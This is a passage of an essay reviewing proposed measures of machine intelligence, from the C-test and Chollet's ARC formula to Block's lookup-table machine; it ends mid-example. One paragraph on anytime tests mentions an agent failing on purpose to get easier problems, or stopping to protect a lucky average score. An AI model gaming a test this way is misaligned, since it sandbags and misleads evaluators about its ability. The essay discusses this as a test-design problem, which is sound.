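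People who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the correlation as strong, though they admit that the experiment was amateur and that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ too. Some agreement is expected, because many IQ tests contain very similar series. The computed complexity, k, also accurately captured how hard people found the questions, according to Hernández-Orallo's 2013 paper. This result is more interesting because nobody used human answers to calculate k, so it is evidence that the formula describes something real about the effort of finding a rule.

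The formula accounts for time but not memory, and people can hold only a few things in mind at once. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* therefore proposes a version that includes only computations possible within a model of human thinking with limited resources. A program using this version solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test.

Even a perfect measure of skill at completing series might not measure intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report the objection that some people we call intelligent excel only at other things. The usual reply is that finding rules also takes memory to store observations and deduction to check a rule against them. That seems a good reason to include series questions in a test, but a weak reason to use only those questions.

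### Smith's test and its critics

Warren Smith's *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006) describes a test in which a problem's difficulty shows up as the time a system spends on it. A program generates problems, and the system under test submits an answer and receives a score. The system can then retry the same problem or ask for the next one, which adds its last score to its total. Each exchange takes one time step, and the system's intelligence is its total score as a function of time.

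This function is a curve, so it may not clearly rank two systems. One may lead after an hour and the other after a day, and different problem generators may favour different systems. Smith says that intelligence therefore seems at first to have infinitely many dimensions. In response, he describes an algorithm that eventually does as well as any other system in every dimension at once, but he calls the obvious versions useless in practice because they are so inefficient.

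One of Legg and Hutter's two main criticisms is that Smith admits only problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They think agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them solve harder problems, in the class NP, so they see no reason to build the restriction into a definition.

As worded, this criticism seems to rest on a mistake. Legg and Hutter explain P as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, but that describes NP, the class named in Smith's own section headings. The courier's question "Is there a route shorter than 30 kilometres?" belongs to NP, since anyone can check a proposed route quickly even if finding one is very hard. A version of the criticism still applies to problems whose answers are hard even to check, such as whether White can force a win from some position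 on an enormous chessboard. It is sensible to leave these out of an exam that a machine has to mark, but odd for a definition of intelligence to exclude them.

Their other criticism, that Smith relies on researchers to contribute the problems, is more serious. Unless the set of problems is fixed, nobody can say what level of difficulty a total of 500 points represents.

Legg and Hutter also fault both Smith's test and the C-test for being passive. The candidate's answer to one question has no effect on the next, whereas succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". This is a fair objection to the tests as measures of agents, but passivity is an advantage when measuring a solver, since an agent can safely serve as a solver only if its answers don't affect later problems. The C-test comes close to testing a solver alone. In Smith's test, the candidate also has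 to decide when to give up on a problem, so its score partly reflects how well it manages its time.

### A small program that passed IQ tests

A surprisingly simple solver did well on such questions. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later called the program a "toy" and said it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

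The program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question. For a series of numbers, it tries a few stock patterns, including constant differences, constant ratios, powers and the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For questions about a missing part of a word, it searches a list of about 25,000 words. On twelve IQ tests it scored between 59 and 112.5, with an average of 96.27, just below the human average of 100. It did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern recognition and worst on tests of language and general knowledge.

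These scores overstate the program's ability, because people retyped most of the questions in a form it could read. It couldn't handle pictures and several other types of question, and for those it received the average score from random guessing. Even so, a program this crude shouldn't come anywhere near 100 on a test that measures intelligence in machines. Sanghi and Dowe's result is a concrete example of Legg and Hutter's worry about a computer with separate routines for each type of IQ question.

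The program also scored slightly higher than people on the C-test and solved some questions with a high k. This was a serious problem for the test, because its questions had a precise, computed difficulty. That difficulty was correct, but only for a solver that starts with nothing. Suppose a rule takes 12 bits to write from scratch. A program that stores the rule in a list of eight needs only 3 bits to pick it, which shortens a blind search by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. Sanghi and Dowe had studied many IQ tests and put the common patterns into the program, so they had done most of the search in advance. Hernández-Orallo argues more generally in *AI Evaluation* that testing a specialised system partly tests the researchers who designed it.

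A test made of questions that such programs can't answer would track what machines can't yet do, which is not the same as intelligence. In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to compile a unique set of intelligence tests for Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that somebody had done so eight years earlier. They accepted that Detterman could easily find questions that would defeat the Perl program. But he would have to replace them as programs improved, just as websites have to keep changing the distorted letters they use to block automated visitors.

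### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) propose a more ambitious test, in which the candidate interacts with environments and earns rewards, as in universal intelligence. They call it an *anytime test* because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. It is meant to work for candidates of any intelligence and speed.

The test adapts both the complexity of the environments and the time allowed in them to the candidate. Adapting the complexity reduces the number of problems needed. If there are 64 levels and the candidate always succeeds up to some level and fails above it, an examiner can start in the middle, halve the remaining range after each result, and find the level with about six problems. Real candidates are less consistent, so a real test needs more. Adapting the time is necessary because a program may act thousands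 of times in a second, while an ape needs several seconds for one action. *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (Insa Cabrera, 2010) describes a prototype for such tests and suggests that a website could run a quick, unreliable version to keep out simple bots, and reserve a long version for decisions with serious consequences.

The environments must meet several conditions for a small sample of them to be informative. One is that the candidate's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. This rules out an environment that gives the same reward whatever the candidate does, and one in which a single mistake leads to a dead end. Many board games fail this condition because a player can reach a position that is lost whatever she does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this with finer scoring, so that losing draughts in 45 moves scores higher than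 losing in 25.

The environments also have to respond quickly, or a short test could take years. The complexity measure therefore adds the logarithm of the longest time that the environment takes to reply to an action:

Ktᵐᵃˣ(μ, n) = min { l(p) + log₂ (longest response time in the first n cycles) },

where p ranges over the programs that produce the environment μ. Despite the resemblance to Kt, the running time here belongs to the environment, so this formula doesn't measure how long the candidate has to think.

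In one simple environment, a ball appears in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee gets a banana for pressing the matching button. A robot could do the same task for points. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) describe this as the idea behind universal tests, which keep the task and change the interface to suit each subject. In the formal model of an agent given earlier, adapting the interface is a way to keep poor eyesight or clumsy hands from lowering a score that should reflect the memory and the solver.

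An agent may still exploit the rules, for example by failing on purpose to get easier problems, as in the computerised exams discussed earlier. The test's research project, anYnt, lists a paper on another such difficulty, "stopping policies", on its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page. For instance, if the score is an average over actions, an agent that has been lucky so far may do best to stop acting. The project later compared people with a learning program.

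### From problems to policies

An environment can have a long description and still be easy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine one that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats those cycles forever. Its shortest program has to list all 1,000 cycles, but an agent with a good memory can wait for the repetition. In another example, the environment is simple unless the agent performs one particular sequence of actions, which leads to a complicated region. With two possible actions and a sequence of 20, about one in a million agents that act at random will reach that region.

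They concluded in 2010 that an environment with a long description isn't necessarily difficult, but that one with a short description must be easy. The second claim looks wrong, since the rules of Go fit on a page and the game takes people years to master. Hernández-Orallo writes in his 2013 paper that very simple rules can lead to extremely intricate solutions. He also reports that some tests had used the length of an environment's rules to estimate its difficulty, and that this was not satisfactory.

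His 2013 paper therefore judges an environment's difficulty by the policies that do well in it. If many simple policies earn high rewards, the environment is easy, and otherwise it is difficult. A policy is simple if its description is short, even if the list of actions it produces is far longer. For example, a hedge maze might have 1,000 junctions on the way out, with two choices at each. Writing down the correct turns may take 1,000 bits. But the policy "keep your right hand on the hedge" takes one sentence and gets a visitor out of any maze whose hedges all connect to the outer one, so such a maze is easy by this standard.

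The definition again relates difficulty to how much work a blind search takes. A solver that tries policies in order of length will reach any 8-bit policy within about 500 attempts, but it may need two billion to reach a 30-bit one. If many policies work, it will probably find one sooner. Each attempt can also take a long time, because the solver may have to follow a policy for many steps to measure how much reward it earns. Hernández-Orallo tried the approach in very small artificial worlds, each a row of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. He found that the worlds differed both in difficulty and in how well they separated good policies from bad ones.

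In this account, the policy governs what the agent does, and the solver's problem is to find that policy. The solver need not be part of the agent. A visitor who finds the right-hand rule by trying several ideas in the maze has done the search herself. If a toy robot leaves the factory with the rule in its memory, an engineer has already done the search for it. If the visitor already knows the rule from an earlier maze and walks at the same speed as the robot, the two will get the same score on a test that times them from entrance to exit.

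## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

The toy robot and the visitor tie because the test only times them in one maze. If the next task were to open a safe, the visitor might learn how, but the robot never would. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases its measure on this difference, defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't met before.

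### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that could also be used to learn many other subjects. A machine can have the same skill without any such abilities. He concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

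Developers have two ways to make a machine more skilled without making it more intelligent. One is to build in what they already know, as the engineers of Deep Blue did. The intelligence is then the engineers', and the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that carry a written proof. The other is to supply more training data. For example, a program for a video game might store every situation it has met, together with the right action, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It can handle only situations close to a stored one, and more data doesn't change how close they must be. But if the game can generate unlimited practice, the program will eventually play superbly, because some stored situation will always be close enough.

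OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, came close to this. It beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. In 2019, Chollet thought that deep learning systems in general resembled the program with the big store, though he accepted that later methods might generalise better.

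Chollet's measure counts only situations that are new to both a system and its developers. Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program answered IQ questions it had never received before, but its developers had studied plenty of similar ones. In Chollet's terms, the program generalised a little beyond its own experience and hardly at all beyond theirs.

### Intelligent systems and skill programs

Chollet's formalism has two levels. An *intelligent system* produces a *skill program*, and the skill program deals with the task. During training, they go through the following steps again and again:

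1. The task generates a situation, such as a position in chess.
2. The intelligent system, which hasn't seen this situation yet, produces a skill program.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may reveal the score only partly or late.
5. The intelligent system updates itself, using the situation, the response and the feedback.

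When training ends, the system produces one last skill program, which is evaluated without further input from the system. *Skill* is the program's average total score over all possible evaluations. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. The network has the skill, but any intelligence belongs to the training procedure.

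The intelligent system and the skill program don't match the agent and its solver well. A skill program turns situations into responses, much as a solver turns problems into answers, but it may also keep a working memory and play a whole game by itself, in which case it is closer to a complete policy. The intelligent system also resembles a solver, because its problem is to find a program that will do well at the task, and its candidate answers are programs. However, the formal model gives a solver the scoring rule, while Chollet's system has to infer from feedback what scores well. His formalism also has no real place for an agent's goal. He assumes that the system aims to produce skilled programs and says that he doesn't try to model why.

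His two levels are therefore better understood as a solver and the solvers it writes. McCarthy would look for intelligence in the procedure that finds the courier's route. On Chollet's view, a finished route-finder has no intelligence, however efficient it is, and the intelligence belongs to whatever produced it, in this case a programmer.

The same system can belong to either level, depending on how it is used. A company that trains a large language model ends up with a frozen network, which looks like a skill program. But if a user shows the network three examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and asks for a program that solves the fourth, the network acts as an intelligent system. The formalism permits both descriptions, and they give different scores.

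### The formula

Chollet measures knowledge, experience and difficulty in the same unit, bits of program length. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the required skill at a task, and let K(Sol) be its Kolmogorov complexity. K(Sol | X) is the length of the shortest program that takes X as input and produces Sol. If X contains most of Sol, this length is small.

*Built-in knowledge* is the share of Sol that the system has before training starts:

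P = [K(Sol) − K(Sol | system)] / K(Sol).

Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts toward P, so a system facing a chess task has about the same P with or without a French dictionary.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the training steps offer, again as a share of Sol:

E = (1 / K(Sol)) × Σ [K(Sol | systemₜ) − K(Sol | systemₜ, dataₜ)],

where systemₜ is the system at step t and dataₜ is what it receives then. A quick learner that has absorbed everything after ten steps pays nothing for sitting through ninety more. A slow learner pays for all hundred, because information it failed to take in the first time is still new to it. For this reason E can exceed 1.

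*Generalization difficulty* is the extent to which the evaluation demands more than the training did. If Train is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, then

GD = K(Sol | Train, system) / K(Sol).

This is zero if the simplest program that fits the training also passes the evaluation. (In words, Chollet describes GD as the share of Sol that Train and the system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and his argument needs the formula's version.)

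The system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

Here θ is the required skill and ω is the value that the person measuring places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that often fails scores lower. Each task contributes skill times generalization difficulty, divided by the relevant information the system started with or later received.

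Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line that a program has to label true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". The program is then tested on −0.1, which is true. The short rule gets this wrong, but a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. He takes this to show that preparing for an uncertain future requires information that the simplest summary of the past leaves out. But he chose the label of the test point, and the short rule would have been right if he had chosen "false", so the example shows only that the simplest rule sometimes fails.

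Chollet's formula counts a task towards intelligence only to the extent that the simplest rule fails, which puts it at odds with the other measures. In the C-test, the simplest rule gives the right continuation of each series, so the questions should have a generalization difficulty near zero, and someone who answered them all would score almost nothing. Universal intelligence likewise favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Chollet's formula also can't distinguish tasks that need insight from arbitrary ones. The man who lays out $10 notes and shoots anyone who says yes in round thirteen has set a task with positive generalization difficulty, but even the most intelligent agent couldn't infer the exception from twelve ordinary rounds.

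### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose Sol is 1,000 bits long, and two learners both reach the required skill every time. Each starts with 200 of the relevant bits. The training examples hold 600 more, but the simplest program that fits the examples keeps only 400 of those. With that program and the built-in knowledge in hand, 400 bits are still missing, so GD is 0.4. The quick learner takes in the examples at first sight, and its experience is 0.6. The slow learner has to go over them repeatedly, and its experience adds up to 1.8. A third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits and needs only a little practice. Setting ω × θ to 1 gives these scores:

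| System | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.10 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. The quick learner scores higher than the slow one, 0.50 to 0.20, only because it used less experience. If the quick learner reached the required skill in only 30% of its training runs, its score would drop to 0.15, below the slow learner's.

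The well-prepared system scores lowest, although it needed the least practice, because built-in knowledge both increases the denominator and limits the numerator. If the system already contains 900 of the 1,000 bits, no more than about 100 can be missing once it also has the training solution, so GD can't be much above 1 − P.

The same arithmetic applies to the language model that fits both levels. If its training text counts as experience, E may be very large, since the network probably needed many exposures to the same information. If the text counts as built-in knowledge, P can't exceed 1, but GD may be close to zero. The model can get a low score under either description, though the two scores can differ.

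The formula doesn't count the time a learner takes. If one learner takes a second to write its program and another takes a century, they get the same score, provided they used the same information. Chollet acknowledges this and suggests that others might add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. He left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful target for research at the time. A score for saved search has the opposite weakness. It counts every try but ignores information acquired beforehand, so a burglar who had learned the combination in advance would get full marks.

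Nobody can compute the formula either, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar built-in knowledge, giving them the same tasks and the same target skill level, and comparing how much experience each needs to reach that level.

Even a perfect measurement of learning efficiency might leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, because an elderly mathematician may be slow to learn anything new and still prove theorems that nobody else can, and few people would call her unintelligent.

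### Block's machine

The extreme case of built-in knowledge is a machine that starts out with every answer it will ever need. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes such a machine for typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour, so a large and clever team can list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

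The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

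One objection is that every machine would then display only the intelligence of its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be different, because its answers would be its own even though people had built it. He does not require those methods to resemble ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they talked and wrote as well as we do but processed information differently.

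Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's formula gives such a table a score of about zero, because the table contains the whole solution from the start, so P is about 1 and GD is about 0. One of the clearest differences between the two theories is that universal intelligence measures what a system can achieve, while Chollet's measure reflects how little prior knowledge and experience the system needed to achieve it.

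The table would be too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates its size for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10,000, so conversations of 100 words need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is the number of entries needed for conversations of just 20 words. An hour of typing at 40 words a minute would need 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ entries. The table would still be too large if it left out nonsense. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words.

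These numbers show that nobody will ever build the machine, but they don't refute Block, because he is attacking a definition. It says that the capacity to reply sensibly is enough for intelligence, and a definition has to hold even for cases that can't be built. If somebody defined prime numbers as odd numbers, an odd multiple of three with more digits than the universe has atoms would refute the definition just as well as 9 does.

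The size of the table does matter for interpreting good behaviour in real machines. A system that replies sensibly in long, unpredictable conversations can't be relying on a complete table, so its behaviour is evidence about its inner processes after all. *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further and argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept for the first hour, since every reply in Block's description is sensible, but after that the machine has no replies left. Block is right that for any test of fixed length, some table would pass. But no finite table passes tests of every length, and a person or a program with general methods doesn't run out of replies in that way.

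### Outputs per bit of description

Choi turns this difference into a definition. The *intelligence density* of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length of the system's full description in bits and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives almost no help in describing the other. A rock scores about zero because it has almost nothing to say, and so does a pseudo-random number generator, because each of its outputs determines the next.

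What matters most to Choi is how the density changes as the problems get bigger. A system *memorizes* if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and it *knows* a subject if its description stays the same size while the outputs multiply without limit. Take multiplication. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits, which makes 700 bits and a density of about 0.01. A table for all pairs of numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries. At about 14 bits each, that makes 140,000 bits and a density of roughly 0.0001. (Choi's own figure is 0.00005, which doesn't follow from his inputs, but the direction is right.)

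The method children learn at school needs the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, or 800 bits altogether. Two numbers of n digits can form about 10²ⁿ pairs, so the density is about 6.6n / 800. It is 0.008 for single digits, 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and 8 for 1,000-digit numbers, and it keeps rising. For Block's machine with 100-word conversations, the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Electronic circuits fall in between. A circuit that adds binary numbers needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays about the same. Choi says that such a circuit computes sums without knowing addition, whereas a short program for adding does know it, even if the two give identical answers up to some length. He presents this as a new prediction. It does follow from the definition, but it sounds odd to deny that the circuit knows addition because of numbers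 it was never meant to add.

A more serious problem is that N counts independent outputs whether or not they are correct. Choi intends this, and says that a system with a rising density and wrong answers is a powerful generalizer with poor calibration. But a program that repeats whatever one types is only a few bits long and gives independent outputs for different inputs, so its density rises faster than that of the multiplication method. Choi treats correctness as a separate requirement, relative to a subject, so the program does not count as knowing how to multiply. It still counts as knowing how to copy, at a very high density. The definition works well for distinguishing a rule from a list, but a ranking by density would put this program near the top.

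Neither Choi nor Chollet gives credit for stored answers, but they disagree about the multiplication program. Choi holds that it knows multiplication, and his theory doesn't address how it got its rules. Chollet thinks the judgment depends entirely on how it got them, and since a programmer supplied them, he attributes the intelligence to the programmer.

### The weather vane and the cost of a new goal

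One can also judge intelligence without considering learning, by how much someone would have to change a system to make it serve a new goal. A weather vane points into the wind almost perfectly, so it would count as highly intelligent if intelligence were success at that goal. But someone would have to rebuild it completely to make it sort photographs or play table tennis, while a capable robot might need only a sentence of instructions.

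To turn this into a score, a tester records how well the system does at a goal after changes of every size, starting with none. The tester then adds up these results, giving less weight to performance that required larger changes. The system's general intelligence is the sum of these totals over many goals, with each goal weighted by its importance. The goals are the tester's, so the system needs no goal of its own.

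The full calculation would cover every possible goal and every possible change, which is impractical. In a practical version, the tester may change only a text file that the system reads before each attempt, and the size of the change is the length of the file. Suppose the weight halves with every 100 characters. A robot that does nothing useful until it has read 100 characters, and then does the job perfectly, scores 0.5 for that goal. One that needs a program of 1,000 characters scores about 0.001. Over 100 equally important goals, the weather vane averages 0.01, since it scores 1 for one goal and 0 for the rest.

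The main weakness of the method is that it rewards prebuilt solutions, which Chollet penalises. Suppose a warehouse holds a million special-purpose machines and has a dial that selects one. Six digits are enough to choose any of them, so if the right machine is there, the warehouse scores about 0.96, well ahead of the flexible robot. Keeping the goals secret from whoever stocks the warehouse helps as long as the goals are really new, so this measure, like Chollet's, depends on what the developers knew in advance. The size of a change is also hard to compare between very different systems, since nobody can say how many characters of text are equivalent to bending a piece of metal.

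### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Along with his formula, Chollet published a practical test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which researchers now call ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a diagonal line continues until it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker receives a new input grid and has to construct the output, including its height and width. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

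Chollet designed the test to keep systems from scoring well through built-in knowledge or extensive training alone. Each of the 1,000 tasks has its own rule. Of these tasks, 400 are for training and 400 are for public evaluation, and he kept the other 200 private so that developers couldn't write solutions in advance. Each task includes only a few examples, which limits experience. People made most of the tasks by hand, because anyone who reconstructed the program behind a computer-generated test such as the C-test could answer every question. The tasks also assume only a short list of basic knowledge, such as knowledge of objects and counting, which is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fair.

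An ARC score is only the percentage of tasks solved, so it measures skill, under conditions intended to make skill hard to gain through built-in knowledge or extensive training. It doesn't measure P or E, and Chollet admitted that he had no figure for the generalization difficulty of the tasks. He also warned that the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that nobody had yet shown that success on ARC predicted success at anything else.

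*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) traces how developers raised scores on ARC. People can solve over 80% of the tasks. The winner of a public competition in 2020 solved 20%, using hand-written operations on grids and a brute-force search through combinations of them. The best competition result reached 30% in 2023 and 55% in 2024, after developers turned to language models. One successful method was to generate a huge number of artificial ARC-style tasks, train a model on them, and then train it further on thousands of variations of each test task's few examples. Another was to have a model write thousands of candidate programs for a task and improve the most promising ones. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 performed as well as people, though its most expensive version cost thousands of dollars per task.

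The scores have since approached 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with tasks that most people still found simple but that were much harder for language models. According to Ferré, o3 solved just a few percent of them. A person who does well on the first set doesn't collapse on the second, so o3's fall suggests that much of its skill was specific to the kinds of task in ARC-AGI-1. The fall doesn't prove this, because current models will naturally score poorly on a test built to be hard for them. The result also describes one model from the spring of 2025, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since then.

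### Whether cheaper answers mean efficient learning

The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of several thousand between o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is strong evidence against the explanation that models do well only because their developers spend huge sums on each answer. If efficiency means computation per answer, it has improved greatly, even allowing for changes in what companies charge.

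Chollet's formula, however, doesn't contain a term for dollars or computation. A learner improves its score by needing fewer examples, but not by using less money or computation to process the same examples. The cost per task also leaves out what the developer spent beforehand generating ARC-like tasks and training a model on them. As with the trained route-finder, that preparation may add very little to the cost of each answer if the model answers enough questions. This is a good reason for a company to pay for it, but it isn't evidence that the model learned efficiently.

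Ferré raises the same doubt about the models that did well up to 2024. Their developers had trained them on millions of synthetic tasks, and some of those may have been so close to the private tasks that a model could retrieve a solution without working one out. He also regards generating thousands of candidates as a form of brute-force search. His own program, MADIL, looks for the description of a task's grids that compresses them most. It uses no synthetic tasks and finds its more complex solutions in under a minute on a single processor, but it solved only 7% of the tasks in the 2024 competition. It also relies on operations that he built in by hand, so its results don't purely reflect an ability to acquire new skills either.

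To determine whether the later gains reflect better learning, one would need to know how many ARC-like tasks each model was trained on, or else measure learning directly. In 2019, Chollet suggested a test format that would measure it directly. The test-taker could ask for new examples of a task at will, propose answers and receive feedback until it was reliably right, and its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. That score would be close to a measure of E, unlike the percentage of grids solved, whatever the price per grid.

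## Whether a score belongs to the solver, the agent or the setting

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in Chollet's series, comes close to the format he suggested in 2019. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and scores higher for using fewer actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in another. Both runs used the same model, and the main difference was the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps and so turns it into an agent.

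If intelligence belongs to the solver, the model is equally intelligent in both runs, and a poor harness hides that intelligence. If it belongs to the whole agent, the runs tested two different agents, because the harness supplies much of the memory and the interface, and a model can't play at all without them. A third view is that even a complete agent has no intelligence by itself, so each score describes an agent together with the games, tools and rules around it.

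### Software and its interpreter

Software does nothing until hardware runs it. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) concludes that the concept of intelligent software is flawed. He calls the mistake *computational dualism*, after René Descartes's theory that mind and body are separate substances that interact through a gland in the brain. In Bennett's view, people who picture an intelligent program inside a mindless computer have kept Descartes's theory and replaced the gland with an interpreter, which turns the program into behaviour.

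Bennett writes a system's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the world in which the system pursues its goals, including its body. The expression has no term for the performance of f₁ alone. A file containing the instructions for the exhaustive route-finder produces gibberish on a processor with a different instruction set. An engineer could also wire a route-finder into a computer so that it finds excellent routes when loaded with a blank file. For any two different files, she could build one computer on which the first does better and another on which the second does, so a ranking of files that ignores the computer is meaningless.

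The argument applies to files, but not to solvers as the formal model defines them. A solver has to return answers, so it corresponds to the program and the interpreter together, f₂(f₁). The computer with the wired-in route-finder is therefore a solver, while the blank file is not. Hardware still affects the budget, but an examiner can count steps instead of seconds, as in Kt.

Bennett would go further and remove the line between an agent and its environment. If someone uses pen and paper to solve a maths problem, Bennett counts the pen and paper as part of the thinking. His theory describes a system within an "abstraction layer", roughly everything that a particular body or computer can register and do. In this theory, a task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs, and intelligence is the ability to use a few examples to find a rule that also works in new cases.

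Bennett argues that a learner should choose the *weakest* rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that permits the most outputs. Suppose the right choice from 5, 6 and 7 was 6, and the right choice from 11, 12 and 13 was 12. "Choose an even number" and "choose a multiple of six" both fit, but the first is weaker because it permits more numbers. He reports experiments in which weak rules generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate of simple ones.

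This result holds within a given abstraction layer, although he also looks for a limit that covers all layers. Anyone who uses it to compare two learners therefore has to give both the same layer, as a defender of the solver would also do.

### Agents in context

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue for the third view without relying on anything special about computers. They define intelligence as a *disposition* to perform tasks successfully. A disposition concerns what something would do in the right conditions, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In the same way, a student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, but it has a minimum. A rock can't play tennis at all, so it doesn't count as even a terrible player.

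Barack and Jaegle use a simple circuit to show what a disposition can belong to. A battery, a copper wire and a socket together will light a bulb screwed into the socket. No one or two of these parts will light it without the rest, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit. Barack and Jaegle think intelligence works the same way. An agent's performance generally changes when its surroundings change, so the disposition to succeed belongs to an "agent-in-context", which may include tools, a language and other agents. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that no single scale can compare all agents.

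The circuit doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Barack and Jaegle themselves say that the battery has its own disposition to produce a current through an attached wire, and that the dispositions of the parts combine to produce the disposition of the whole. An electrician can measure a battery's contribution with a voltmeter and predict which of two batteries will make a bulb brighter. People also attribute dispositions to parts in everyday life. They call a wine glass fragile even though it may shatter on a stone floor and survive a fall onto a thick carpet.

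Their view is more convincing where a change of context reverses a comparison. Suppose one diplomat speaks only Hungarian and another only Spanish. The first negotiates brilliantly in Budapest but can't communicate in Lima, and the reverse is true of the second. The question of which is the better negotiator may have no useful answer unless we specify the city.

### Changing one part at a time

A cycling coach can compare two riders by putting them on the same bicycle on the same track. Neither rider could set a time without a bicycle, but the difference between their times still comes from the riders. A part can depend completely on the rest of a system and still make a measurable difference to how the system performs, which is a good reply to Bennett and to Barack and Jaegle.

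How far the result applies beyond that bicycle is a separate matter. The score of solver i in setting j can be written as

yᵢⱼ = m + sᵢ + cⱼ + dᵢⱼ.

Here m is the average of all the scores, sᵢ is how far the solver's average lies above or below m, and cⱼ is the same for the setting. The *interaction*, dᵢⱼ, is the part of the score that the other terms don't account for.

If every interaction is zero, one solver beats another by the same margin in every setting, so a test in any one setting measures that margin. Small interactions change the margin but not the order. For example, the exhaustive route-finder beat the greedy one for both delivery robots, but by different amounts. Large interactions can reverse the order, and then which solver is better overall depends on how much weight each setting is given.

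The ranking of two solvers can reverse depending on whether mistakes are permanent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes actions that make progress, actions that only need retrying and actions that put the goal out of reach. Suppose a bold solver makes progress on 60% of its attempts at a step, wastes 30% and ruins the task on 10%. A cautious solver makes progress on 30%, wastes 69% and ruins the task on 1%.

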